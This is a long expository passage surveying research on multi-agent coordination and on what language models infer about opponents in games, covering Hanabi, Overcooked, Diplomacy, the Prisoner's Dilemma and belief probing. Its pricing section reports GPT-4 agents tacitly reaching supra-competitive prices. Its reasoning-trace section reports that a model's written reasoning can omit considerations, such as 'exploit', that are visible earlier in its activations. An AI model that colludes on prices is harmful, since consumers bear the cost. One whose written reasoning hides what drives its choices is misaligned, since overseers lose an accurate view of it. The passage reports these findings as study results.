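The comparison fails when a partner does something that no training partner did. Such situations have no weight in the sum, so training has not shaped the agent's response to them, and the agent may do something pointless.

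### Agents that trained with copies of themselves

In *self-play*, an agent trains with copies of itself. Researchers compare its score with those copies to its *cross-play* score, which it gets with partners that trained separately. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains the difference with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. Nine of the levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9, but only if both players choose the same one. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine better levers and then act as if every partner would choose it too. Two agents that trained separately will choose the same one only 1/9 of the time, for an average score of 0.11. They would do better if both chose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

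Hu and colleagues' method, *Other-Play*, randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of the game for each partner during training. In the lever game, this makes the agent's partners equally likely to choose any of the nine interchangeable levers, so the agent learns to choose the lever that pays 0.9.

Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank. The team trained 12 agents with each method, varying the network's design and the random seed.

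| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents had developed private codes. One agent hinted at a particular colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but a partner from another training run took the hint to mean it should play its second card. The extra task of predicting whether a card was playable improved cross-play even more than Other-Play did. Hu and colleagues think it encouraged agents to act on what the hints literally revealed.

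Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 with the first and 9.15 with the second. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so its score with similar agents predicted its score with people poorly.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, had found a similar problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. They trained one agent in self-play and another in a small population of agents. They also recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained a third agent with a model that imitated about half of these games. The first two agents did very well with their training partners but much worse with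 a second model, which imitated the rest. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots and waited for its soup while its human partner filled the other.

Sixty people then played with one agent each, and the agent that had trained with the human model scored significantly higher than the other two. The result was weaker than in simulation, perhaps because people adapted to their partners. Carroll and colleagues had excluded 41 recordings in which people mostly got in the agent's way or just watched it. With these included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

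They also measured how well each agent's own strategy predicted what its human partners did. The self-play agents' strategies predicted people badly, while the imitation model predicted them fairly well. Since a self-play agent expects its partner to act as it would, this test comes close to measuring the accuracy of its implicit belief about its partner.

Later methods changed the beliefs that agents learn in training. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) trains agents to interpret past actions as if a fixed reference strategy had produced them, which discourages private codes. In three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play, and Off-Belief Learning had a much smaller gap between the two scores. Other researchers varied the training partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an Overcooked agent with partners that followed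 deliberately different conventions, and in a test with 25 people it outscored an expert human partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied the kitchens as well. Agents trained in a single kitchen failed in 100 new ones, even if they had trained with varied partners.

### Partners with other goals

A varied population of training partners can still leave out some payoffs. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient dish. An agent trained with a population of efficient partners met only partners who made onion soup. When paired with a person who disliked onions and was making tomato soup, it spoiled the soup. The population covered many ways of making onion soup but included no partner who wanted something else, which in effect gave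 such partners zero probability.

Agents can also fail to cooperate when they know each other's payoffs exactly. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested this with agents that maximise a welfare function and punish partners that appear to cheat, much like Clifton and Riché's learning tit-for-tat. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins. They could collect cooperation coins only by stepping on them together, and these coins benefited one agent more than the other. Each agent could also collect disagreement coins of its own colour without the other's help.

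Under a utilitarian welfare function, the agents should always go for the cooperation coins. Under one that penalises inequality, the agent that gains less from cooperation coins should sometimes take a disagreement coin, and the other agent should not punish it. Stastny and colleagues scored each pair from 0 for a complete failure to cooperate to 1 for the best possible result under either function.

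| Agent in one role | Other agent is utilitarian | Other agent penalises inequality | Other agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Penalises inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same two welfare functions gave 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other, probably because the conflict arises only when the agent that gains less cares about inequality. That agent then takes disagreement coins, and its utilitarian partner punishes it. When the roles are reversed, the utilitarian agent never takes those coins, so its partner has no reason to punish it.

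An agent that accepts either function avoids most of the damage. If it finds that its partner is following the other function, it chooses again at random between the two instead of punishing. But a partner that insists on one function will always get its way. Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off is unavoidable, because a strategy flexible enough to do well with partners that follow different norms can be exploited.

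### Building in a model of other agents

Some designs give the agent a separate component for predicting others. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to watch other agents in small grid worlds and predict their next actions. One part of the network summarises an agent's behaviour in past episodes, another summarises the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to make the prediction. ToMnet's weights hold what the agents in training had in common, which serves as a prior, while the summaries add what is particular to one agent and so serve as a posterior.

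The simplest ToMnet experiment shows how the training population sets the network's prior about new agents. Each agent chose among five actions with fixed probabilities. In one population, almost every agent strongly preferred a single action, while in another most agents mixed their actions more evenly. After an observer sees a new agent move left once, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 0.96 that it will move left again if it comes from the first population, but only 0.25 if it comes from the second. ToMnet learned to make nearly optimal predictions for whichever population it had trained on, and did worse on agents from a different one.

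Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested ToMnet on agents that sought particular objects. After one episode, ToMnet could usually distinguish agents with a favourite object from those that took the nearest one. If an agent went out of its way for a distant object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would do so again. ToMnet did not have to estimate payoffs explicitly, but its internal summaries separated agents by preferred object.

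In another test, objects sometimes swapped places where the agent could not see them. ToMnet could see the whole grid, but it correctly predicted that the agent would head for the old location. It made similar predictions even when it had never seen a swap in training. ToMnet could also learn to report where an agent believed the objects were, but only from training examples in which agents stated their beliefs. ToMnet only observed the agents, so its predictions never affected them.

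An agent that plays Diplomacy has no such luxury. In this board game, seven players compete for territory and often depend on each other's support. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built agents for a version without messages. They started with a network that imitated human games. Let $\tau(a)$ be the probability it gives to action $a$, and let $U(a)$ be the payoff a player expects from $a$. The player then chooses $a$ with probability proportional to

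$$\tau(a)\,e^{U(a)/\lambda}.$$

The higher a player's $\lambda$, the more it imitates people instead of maximising its payoff. For example, suppose people attack 20% of the time in some position and hold otherwise, and attacking is worth 0.1 more than holding. A player with $\lambda=0.1$ attacks about 40% of the time, and one with $\lambda=0.01$ almost always attacks.

In this model $\lambda$ is the player's type, which each player knows, and the distribution of types is common knowledge, as in Harsanyi's scheme. Two of these agents entered a 200-game tournament with 62 people, and both had higher average scores than every person who had played more than two games. The common-knowledge assumption was evidently good enough for the agents to play well, although the human players had never agreed to any such distribution. The types differ in how closely they follow human habits, but the payoff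 for winning territory is the same for everyone, so the model leaves out uncertainty about what other players want.

### Working out who the partner is

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that learned to identify their partners without a separate component for it. The agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, so each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets −1 and its partner gets 2.

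Each learning agent was a small network that took in the whole history of the current episode. It played half of its episodes with another learning agent and half with a partner that followed a fixed rule. A rule consisted of five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to work out from the history what kind of partner they were facing.

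Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One was a standard method called A2C, which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. The other, *predictive policy improvement*, trains a network to predict what the agent will observe, earn and do next. The agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and estimate the payoff $\hat Q(a)$ of each action. If the network expects the agent itself to choose $a$ with probability $p(a)$, the agent chooses it with probability proportional to

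$$p(a)\,e^{\beta \hat Q(a)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly payoffs matter. This has the same form as the Diplomacy formula, with the agent's own habits in place of human ones. The network then retrains on the games that result. (Weis and colleagues relate the end point of this process to Meulemans and colleagues' subjective embedded equilibrium.)

With both methods, learning agents came to cooperate with each other, in experiments with ten random seeds. Weis and colleagues then changed the set-up in two ways, and each change led to mutual defection:

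- They told each agent at the start of an episode whether its partner was a learner and, if not, what rule it followed.
- They removed the fixed-rule partners, so that the agents trained only with another learner.

To find out why, the researchers built up the result in stages. An agent trained only with fixed-rule partners learned to identify a partner's rule within an episode and switch to the best response. Its weights did not change during the episode, so it adapted only by responding to the history, a process called *in-context learning*.

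They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned *extortion*, which means rewarding a partner's cooperation just enough to keep it cooperating while taking most of the gains. For example, an extorter might always defect after its partner defects, but cooperate with probability 5/7 after its partner cooperates. The partner then loses 1 by cooperating but expects to gain $2\times 5/7\approx 1.43$ in the next round. Its best response is to always cooperate, which earns it about 0.43 per round, while the extorter gets about 1.29. If the partner always defected, both would get nothing. An agent that looks for the best response is therefore easy to exploit. In the experiment, the new agent earned about 0.9 per round with predictive policy improvement and about 1.25 with A2C.

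Finally, two extorters trained with each other. If each agent reciprocates cooperation more than half the time, both gain by cooperating more. The extorters shifted towards cooperation within episodes, and training reinforced this shift until they cooperated. The A2C agents were less stable at this stage and went back to defecting with some random seeds.

This would also explain why identifying the partner led to defection. An agent that knows it is facing another learner can treat that as a separate case and doesn't have to respond to its partner's behaviour, so its partner has no responses to shape. Uncertainty about the partner therefore helped to produce cooperation here, whereas it prevented cooperation among the assurance types in the cooperation game.

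The test without fixed-rule partners is harder to interpret for predictive policy improvement, because Weis and colleagues also replaced its initial training data with random play. But A2C agents had no such data, and they ended up defecting too. The fixed-rule partners had no payoffs, so an agent could do well by identifying its partner's rule without inferring any payoffs. Both learners also came from the same kind of training pool, so each had learned to expect the kind of partner it got.

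### Learning to set prices

Firms that use algorithms to set prices face a similar repeated game, since each can gain by undercutting the other but both lose from a price war. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated such a market with *Q-learning*, a simple method that keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation. A situation consisted only of the prices both firms had charged in the previous period. The algorithms had no information about demand or about the rival's costs and profits, and they could not communicate.

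With a unit cost of 1, two firms that each maximised their profit in a single period would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist would charge about 1.92. The algorithms settled on prices in between, and their profits were typically 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other did the same in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish undercutting, as in the equilibria that folk theorems describe.

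Other researchers dispute that explanation. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argue that prices can be high because algorithms explore too little to learn that undercutting is profitable. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that prices stayed high when an algorithm updated only its estimate for the price it had charged, but fell to around the competitive level when it also calculated what it would have earned at other prices.

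In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) ran a form of cross-play test by pairing pricing algorithms that had learned to charge high prices with rivals from other training runs. The high prices consistently broke down, which suggests that each algorithm had adapted to one particular rival, much like the Hanabi agents with their private codes. A threat to punish undercutting is useful only if the rival has learned to respond to it. When the researchers restricted the strategies that the algorithms could learn, leaving less room for overfitting to one rival, the high prices survived the change of rival.

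Language models can reach high prices much faster than Q-learners. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent saw past prices and its own results, and could leave notes for itself. Within 300 periods, the agents were charging more than the competitive price without being told to collude. They charged less when the prompt reminded them that lower prices usually increase sales volume, but their prices stayed above the competitive level. The agents' notes mentioned the danger of a price war, and the researchers found evidence that this concern contributed to the high prices. Unlike a Q-learner, a language model already has general knowledge of how rivals tend to react, so it needs far less experience in the market.

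A forecaster who knew both firms' payoffs could calculate the competitive price and the monopoly price, but not where between them the algorithms' prices would settle. Asker and colleagues changed the outcome by changing the learning rule, and Fish and colleagues changed it with a sentence in the prompt. Both kept the firms' payoffs fixed. A Q-learner has no beliefs about its rival's payoffs. Its Q-table reflects how the rival has behaved, so a forecaster would need to consider how the algorithm learns and which rival it learned with.

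### Agents from different developers

Hu and colleagues distinguish two versions of the problem of playing with strangers. In *zero-shot coordination*, developers agree on a training method but train their agents separately, and the agents cannot adapt to each other during play. In *ad hoc teamwork*, an agent joins partners that may have been built in any way and usually has to learn about them as they play. Agents from unrelated developers are closer to ad hoc teamwork, but most of the cross-play scores come from zero-shot coordination.

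Researchers usually measure zero-shot coordination by running one program several times with different random seeds. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was a fair substitute for having several developers each write their own program. They trained Other-Play agents for the cooperative card game Yokai, using 22 versions of the program that differed in details such as network design and learning schedule. They discarded 11 versions whose agents played badly even with their own partners. In the rest, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error. So the details hardly mattered, at least in this game, as long as every developer had agreed to use Other-Play.

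Without that agreement, the usual test can be very misleading. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports on one reinforcement learning method whose Hanabi agents averaged 24.43 out of 25 with partners from other training runs, but only 4.41 with a program that follows conventions used by human players.

Chirra and colleagues instead had a language model write the agent as a computer program. The model had up to two hours to write and improve the program, and could test it only against itself. The instructions said that the program should coordinate well with partners written independently. The table compares these programs with trained agents in two Overcooked kitchens where the partners have to establish a convention during the game. Cross-play here pairs agents from separate runs of the same method.

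| How the agent was made | First kitchen: self-play | First kitchen: cross-play | Second kitchen: self-play | Second kitchen: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play training | 145 | −81 | 194 | −30 |
| Other-Play training | 121 | −3 | 175 | −11 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 161 | 155 | 214 | 177 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 | 172 | 231 | 218 |

Programs written by models from different companies also worked together. In every Overcooked and Yokai set-up that Chirra and colleagues tested, pairing a program by an OpenAI model with one by an Anthropic model gave better results than the best earlier methods achieved when agents from the same method were paired. Weaker models wrote less compatible programs. In Hanabi, unless the model had a written description of human conventions, its programs averaged at most about 19.5 points with each other, well below the best trained agents.

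These programs had only played with copies of themselves, so their expectations about partners must have come from somewhere other than the usual training population. One source was the instruction, because when Chirra and colleagues told the models to maximise self-play scores instead, the stronger models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. Another was probably the models' general knowledge. They share much of it because they learned from similar text, so the results may not carry over to a partner whose developer used very different data. Memorised solutions are a less likely explanation, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard kitchens and its programs also did well in two new ones.

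In Hanabi, Yokai and Overcooked, both players receive the same score, so neither has a reason to hide what it wants or to doubt what the other wants. Stastny and colleagues' agents had conflicting interests, but each knew the other's payoffs. In a test closer to the case of agents from unrelated developers, each team would choose its own training method and training partners, and would give its agent payoffs that the other team did not know.

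## Experiments on what language models infer about opponents

Suppose a language model plays the cooperation game as an assurance type, and a researcher wants to know how likely it thinks its partner is to cooperate. The researcher can ask the model, which might answer 0.8. The researcher can also train a *probe*, a simple classifier that estimates a quantity from the model's activations (the numbers its layers produce as it processes text), and the probe might give 0.7. Or the researcher can watch what the model does. If it defects, it acts as though the probability were below 2/3. In game theory an agent has one belief, so the three measurements should agree, but in experiments they often differ.

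### Three models and three games

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared all three measures in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, whose weights are public. The models played three kinds of game:

- In repeated matrix games, the model and an opponent each choose A or B. The prompt gives both players' payoffs and the history so far. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to estimate.
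- In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20, and the model has to guess an opponent's card.
- In The Chameleon, four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word. One of them, the chameleon, doesn't know the word and tries to blend in. The unknowns are the word and the chameleon's identity.

The researchers prompted the models to give only their action, without any reasoning. They recorded the models' activations just before each choice, trained linear probes on games with known answers, and tested the probes on other games. They also asked the models to state in words the quantities the probes were trained to predict.

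The decoded beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones in four of five tests. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers used a cruder method because they could not train an ordinary probe. Someone who only asks a model what it thinks may therefore underestimate how much information it has.

A probe might also make the inference itself, since it is trained on correct answers. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw contents of Llama's prompts, such as the payoffs and past actions. It estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, since that takes little more than counting. But it did no better than chance at finding a game's equilibrium or telling two types of opponent apart. The probe did clearly better at both, so Llama must have made part of those inferences.

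### Telling opponents apart

In another experiment, the prompt said that the opponent was one of two types, and the model had to work out which. There were three versions of the task:

1. In the one-step task, the prompt gives each type's strategy. In one example, the first type plays A 28% of the time and the second plays it 63% of the time, so the model has to compare these figures with the history.
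2. In the two-step task, each round is either red or blue, and each type has a different strategy for each colour. The model has to sort the history by colour before comparing.
3. In the three-step task, the prompt gives only the payoffs that go with each type. The model has to work out how each type would play, estimate how this opponent has played, and match the two.

The three-step task comes closest to inferring payoffs from behaviour. In one example, whatever the model wins, the opponent loses. If the opponent is the first type, the model gets 3.7 when both play A, 9.1 when only the model does, 8.5 when only the opponent does, and 4.2 when neither does. In equilibrium, the opponent plays A with the probability $q$ that leaves the model indifferent between its actions:

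$$3.7q+9.1(1-q)=8.5q+4.2(1-q),\qquad\text{so } q\approx 0.51 .$$

The same calculation gives 0.70 for the second type, so an opponent that has played A in 11 of 15 rounds is more likely to be that type.

With the larger models, the linear probes identified the type more than 75% of the time in the one-step task, but less than 65% of the time in the two-step task. In the three-step task, accuracy stayed at about that level or fell further, sometimes nearly to the 50% expected from guessing. The models' stated beliefs also became less accurate. A more flexible, nonlinear probe showed a decline too, which suggests that the linear probe was not just missing information stored in a more complicated form.

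Some of this decline may come from the tasks themselves. In the two examples above, an ideal observer would name the right type after 15 rounds about 92% of the time in the one-step task but only 78% of the time in the three-step task. The types are harder to tell apart in the three-step task because its two values, 0.51 and 0.70, are closer together than the one-step task's 0.28 and 0.63. Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ in more than the number of steps.

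The models' actions followed a different pattern. When the prompts included payoffs in all three tasks, the models chose the best response to the real type less often in the two-step task than in the one-step task. But they chose it most often in the three-step task, where Llama did so 94% of the time and Qwen 86%. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the history and payoffs without working out the type, or that the strategies listed in the other prompts may have misled them.

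A simpler reason may be that a model can do well in the three-step task without knowing the opponent's type. If the opponent plays a mixed equilibrium strategy, as in the example, both of the model's actions have the same expected payoff, so neither is a mistake. If the equilibrium strategy is a single action, the opponent repeats it and the best response is easy to see. Success in the task is therefore weak evidence of how the model would act when the type mattered.

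Sobotka and colleagues also tested the beliefs stated by some commercial models, whose activations they could not see. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning, became less accurate as the number of steps grew. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing first, did better in the two-step task than in the one-step task, apparently because they could use the extra evidence about the type that the second pair of strategies gives.

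### Updating on new evidence

Bayes' rule says exactly how much each action should change a belief about the opponent's type. Let $b_t$ be the probability the model gives to the second type after $t$ rounds, and let $\pi_1(a_t)$ and $\pi_2(a_t)$ be the probabilities with which the two types would take the action $a_t$ that the model has just seen. Then

$$\ln\frac{b_t}{1-b_t}-\ln\frac{b_{t-1}}{1-b_{t-1}}=\ln\frac{\pi_2(a_t)}{\pi_1(a_t)} .$$

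In the one-step example, the left side should be $\ln(0.63/0.28)\approx 0.81$ when the opponent plays A and about −0.67 when it plays B. A single A should raise the probability of the second type from 0.5 to 0.69.

The *Bayesian coherence coefficient* is the correlation, across many games, between the changes in a model's beliefs and the changes Bayes' rule requires. It is 1 if the changes are always in the right proportion and 0 if they are unrelated. The coefficient doesn't depend on where the beliefs started, so a model with a bad prior can still score well.

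Early in a game, the models' decoded beliefs had much higher coefficients than their stated beliefs. But the coefficient for decoded beliefs fell by more than half by the tenth round of the matrix games and by the third turn of poker and The Chameleon. (In those two games, the researchers had no formula for how an opponent would behave, so they took the probabilities from the language models themselves.) Llama's updates in the matrix games were about the right size at first but later became too small. The stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also became less coherent, but more slowly.

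Llama's activations may help explain this. After 15 rounds, the opponent's first and most recent actions were the easiest to read from them, and those in the middle were the hardest. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and end of a game and defecting in between.

### From beliefs to actions

Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best response to each decoded estimate of the opponent's strategy in the matrix games, to measure what the models lost by not acting on their decoded beliefs. These responses would have earned more than the models' own play in about 95% of games. Llama's own play went 34.4% of the way from random choice to the best possible payoff, and responding to the decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap. Best responses to the models' stated beliefs would also have earned more than their own play.

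The 95% figure includes every game where the model could have done better, however slightly. An assurance type that believes its partner has a 0.9 chance of cooperating expects 3.6 from cooperating. If it cooperates only 95% of the time, it expects about 3.57, and the game would be included. The 34.4% figure is therefore a better measure of how badly Llama played. The result also concerns the opponent's strategy, which the simple predictor could estimate almost as well from the raw history. So the models made poor use of a count that was readily available to them, whether or not they had formed a belief about it.

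One cause was Llama's preference for the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response to its decoded belief. When B was the best response, the probability it gave B was much lower on average and varied widely. Llama still preferred A when the researchers listed B first. GPT-5.4 mini had a similar bias towards B, while the reasoning models had little bias.

The researchers also tried *steering*, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to push a belief in a chosen direction. In the matrix games, they steered the models towards believing that the opponent was using a different strategy. In about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance, the models' choices moved towards those they would have made against an opponent actually using that strategy. In poker, steering gpt-oss had almost no effect. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt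 changed the models' choices much more than steering did, but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

The gap was smaller in GPT-5.4 mini. Best responses to its stated beliefs would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of games where each player had two actions, but in 28.1% when the researchers added a third action.

*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compares models' stated beliefs with their actions in five card, dice and board games. It corrects for agreement by chance, because even a random action is a best response about half the time in some of these games. Where the models' actions depended on the state of the game, a Qwen model's actions agreed with its stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance, a Mistral model's 17 points more often, and an OLMo model's no more often than chance. Some of the mismatch may reflect different assumptions about the opponent, because the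 question about beliefs included an instruction to assume an unexploitable opponent and the request for an action did not.

*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) tested language models in a game with hidden information and found, in a limited form, the gap between beliefs and actions that it had predicted. The models' stated beliefs were fluent but poorly calibrated, so their confidence was a poor guide to how often they were right.

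### Does a probe reading count as a belief?

Sobotka and colleagues use "belief" to mean the most accurate estimate of an unknown that a linear probe can read when the model chooses its action. They don't use the word as philosophers or cognitive scientists do, and they don't assume that the model acts on the estimate. In a game, the unknown has a true value, so they can judge the estimate by its accuracy.

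One objection is that a probe may pick up only part of what guides the model's actions. Steering would then have a weak effect even if the model did act on its beliefs, because the researchers would have changed the wrong thing. The researchers reply that later parts of the network could still easily read accurate information, and that the model didn't make full use of it. They add that the objection doesn't affect the payoff comparison, which involves no steering.

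The reply supports the claim that the models had information they didn't use. Whether that information counts as a belief depends on the definition. By Harsanyi's definition, an agent can't have a belief that it fails to act on. But that definition works only for consistent choices, and Llama's weren't consistent. Renaming the actions changed how likely it was to pick the better one, even though the payoffs and the evidence stayed the same. No belief about the opponent could explain that change, so Llama's actions don't imply a stable belief either.

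A probe reading of 0.9 for "my partner will cooperate" may therefore show a forecaster that the model has good evidence of cooperation, but not that an assurance type will cooperate in response.

### Beliefs in written reasoning

The open models in these tests had to act without reasoning in writing. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tracks the beliefs of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, as it writes out its reasoning. The model played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against five kinds of opponent. One always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. *Tit for tat* copied the model's previous action, and *grim* cooperated until the model defected once, then defected for the rest of the game. The prompt showed the ten most recent rounds but didn't name the opponent's strategy.

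After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers asked the model two multiple-choice questions, one about who its opponent was and one about what the model itself would do, and recorded the probability of each answer. Over 250 games, changes in the stated belief predicted later changes in the intended action better than the other way round. The belief typically settled 29% of the way through the reasoning if the opponent always defected, and 88% of the way through if the opponent played tit for tat. The intended action settled near the very end.

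The model could act well without correct beliefs about its opponent. It identified the random opponent only 26% of the time but still gave a probability of 0.87 to the best action, which was to defect. The model also tended to defect when it was unsure.

The same tendency hurt the model against tit for tat, where the best response is to cooperate. In nearly half of those rounds, the model concluded that it was facing a different opponent. In 94.6% of these cases it had given the right answer earlier, though an answer that keeps changing will sometimes be right by luck. The evidence was also ambiguous, because tit for tat, grim and an opponent that always defects leave identical records after ten rounds of mutual defection. The model could have identified tit for tat by cooperating once, but given its belief about the opponent, it had no reason to try.

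Some considerations appeared in the model's activations before they appeared in its text. In one round against tit for tat, the researchers detected the word "exploit" in the activations 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model first wrote it. A model's written reasoning, even when recorded in full, may therefore leave out things that affect its choice.

### Opponents whose beliefs are known

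*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) uses opponents that have beliefs for a model to infer, unlike opponents that follow fixed rules. The game is hide-and-seek, with the same payoffs as matching pennies. Each match lasts 50 rounds. In each round, both players choose 0 or 1, and the seeker tries to match the hider's choice.

A level-0 opponent in this study learns how often the model chooses each action. Level-1 and level-2 opponents assume that the model is also learning about them. Because the opponents are programs, the researchers know before every round both the probability $b$ that the opponent gives to the model choosing 1 and the probability $q$ that the opponent will choose 1. A model that reports $b$ is stating a second-order belief. To choose well, it needs only a rough estimate of $q$, because the best response is the same whether $q$ is 0.51 or 0.99.

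Payoffs are a poor test of beliefs in this game. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good actions. Against level-2 opponents, its average payoff per match rose by about 16 points as seeker, to 2.3, and by about 13 points as hider, to −1.2. Payoffs also improved for a version that had learned to name the opponent's strategy and next action as well. When they tested that version's forecasts of $q$, the average squared error was 0.131, whereas always answering 0.5 would have given 0.052.

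Training on $q$ itself worked better, as long as the prompt described the opponent's type and settings. The error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, but in a later test, removing the description raised it from 0.012 to 0.052. Leaving the description out of half the training examples made this increase smaller but did not eliminate it.

The stronger GPT-5.4 could do the calculations, since it forecast $q$ almost perfectly in most cases when given the opponent's exact rules. But when it had to infer $b$ from the history alone, its average squared error was 0.027, about twice the 0.013 it would have got by always answering 0.5.

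Xie and colleagues then found that GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 66.7% of decisions when the prompt contained its own estimate of $b$, and in 96.3% when the prompt contained the true value. Beliefs taken from other matches did not help in the same way, so the content of the belief mattered, not just its presence in the prompt.

These percentages come from only 54 decisions in six matches, so they are imprecise. Because the matches were recorded, GPT-5.4's choices could not affect what its opponent did next. Using $b$ also takes little reasoning. If a seeker expects the hider to choose 1, it will probably choose 1 too, so the hider should choose 0. Still, GPT-5.4 was clearly better at using a correct belief than at forming one.

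GPT-5.4's difficulty seems to differ from Llama's. In a separate test with 54 decisions, it always chose the best response to its own forecast, so any mistakes came from the forecast. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B also often failed to choose the best response to its forecast. It named the action that fitted its prediction in 394 of 1,000 rounds as seeker, compared with 959 of 1,000 as hider.

Asking GPT-5.4 to state its expectations before acting raised its payoff against level-2 opponents by 9 points per match when it played the hider, but made no clear difference when it played the seeker. Asking Qwen2.5-32B to do so lowered its payoff by about 27 to 32 points against an opponent that repeated winning moves and changed losing ones.

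### Giving the model a hypothesis about its opponent

If language models use beliefs better than they form them, another program could form the beliefs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *SAGE*. They had noticed that when a language model repeatedly estimated how likely its opponent was to make a given move in the same situation, its answers could range from 10% to 90%.

SAGE compares the opponent's past play with a list of known styles, such as a bluffer or a cautious player, and gives the language model the probability that the opponent fits each one. It also provides an equilibrium strategy as a starting point and, when similar situations have come up before, lists considerations the model may have missed. Chen and colleagues tested it in Leduc Hold'em (a small version of poker), Liar's Dice (a bluffing game) and Goofspiel (a game of simultaneous bids). The table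 gives the average payoff per game against six styles of opponent.

| What the language model receives | Leduc Hold'em | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the game | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.44 |
| Probabilities of opponent styles | 0.93 | 0.20 | 2.05 |
| Equilibrium strategy | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.41 |
| Everything in SAGE | 1.14 | 0.49 | 2.74 |

Removing information about the opponent from the full system lowered the payoff by 0.97 in Goofspiel, but by only 0.13 in Leduc Hold'em and 0.06 in Liar's Dice, where the equilibrium strategy mattered more. Each average covers 360 games, so the smallest differences may be noise.

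SAGE's list included the styles that the opponents used, so the designers supplied the grain of truth, as Kang did with a menu of strategies. Chen and colleagues also ran SAGE against ten other game-playing agents, most of which were not designed to fit any style on the list. SAGE at least broke even against eight of them in Liar's Dice and Goofspiel, but only five in Leduc Hold'em, where it lost almost 3 points per game to a language model that had only the equilibrium strategy.

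### Rock-paper-scissors against people and bots

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about how well language models infer what opponents will do. They had four models play rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots, for 300 rounds at a time, and compared them with 411 people who had played the same bots. Some bots followed a simple pattern, such as usually playing whatever would beat their opponent's last move. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 beat these bots more often than people did, mainly because they spotted the patterns sooner. GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game history grew.

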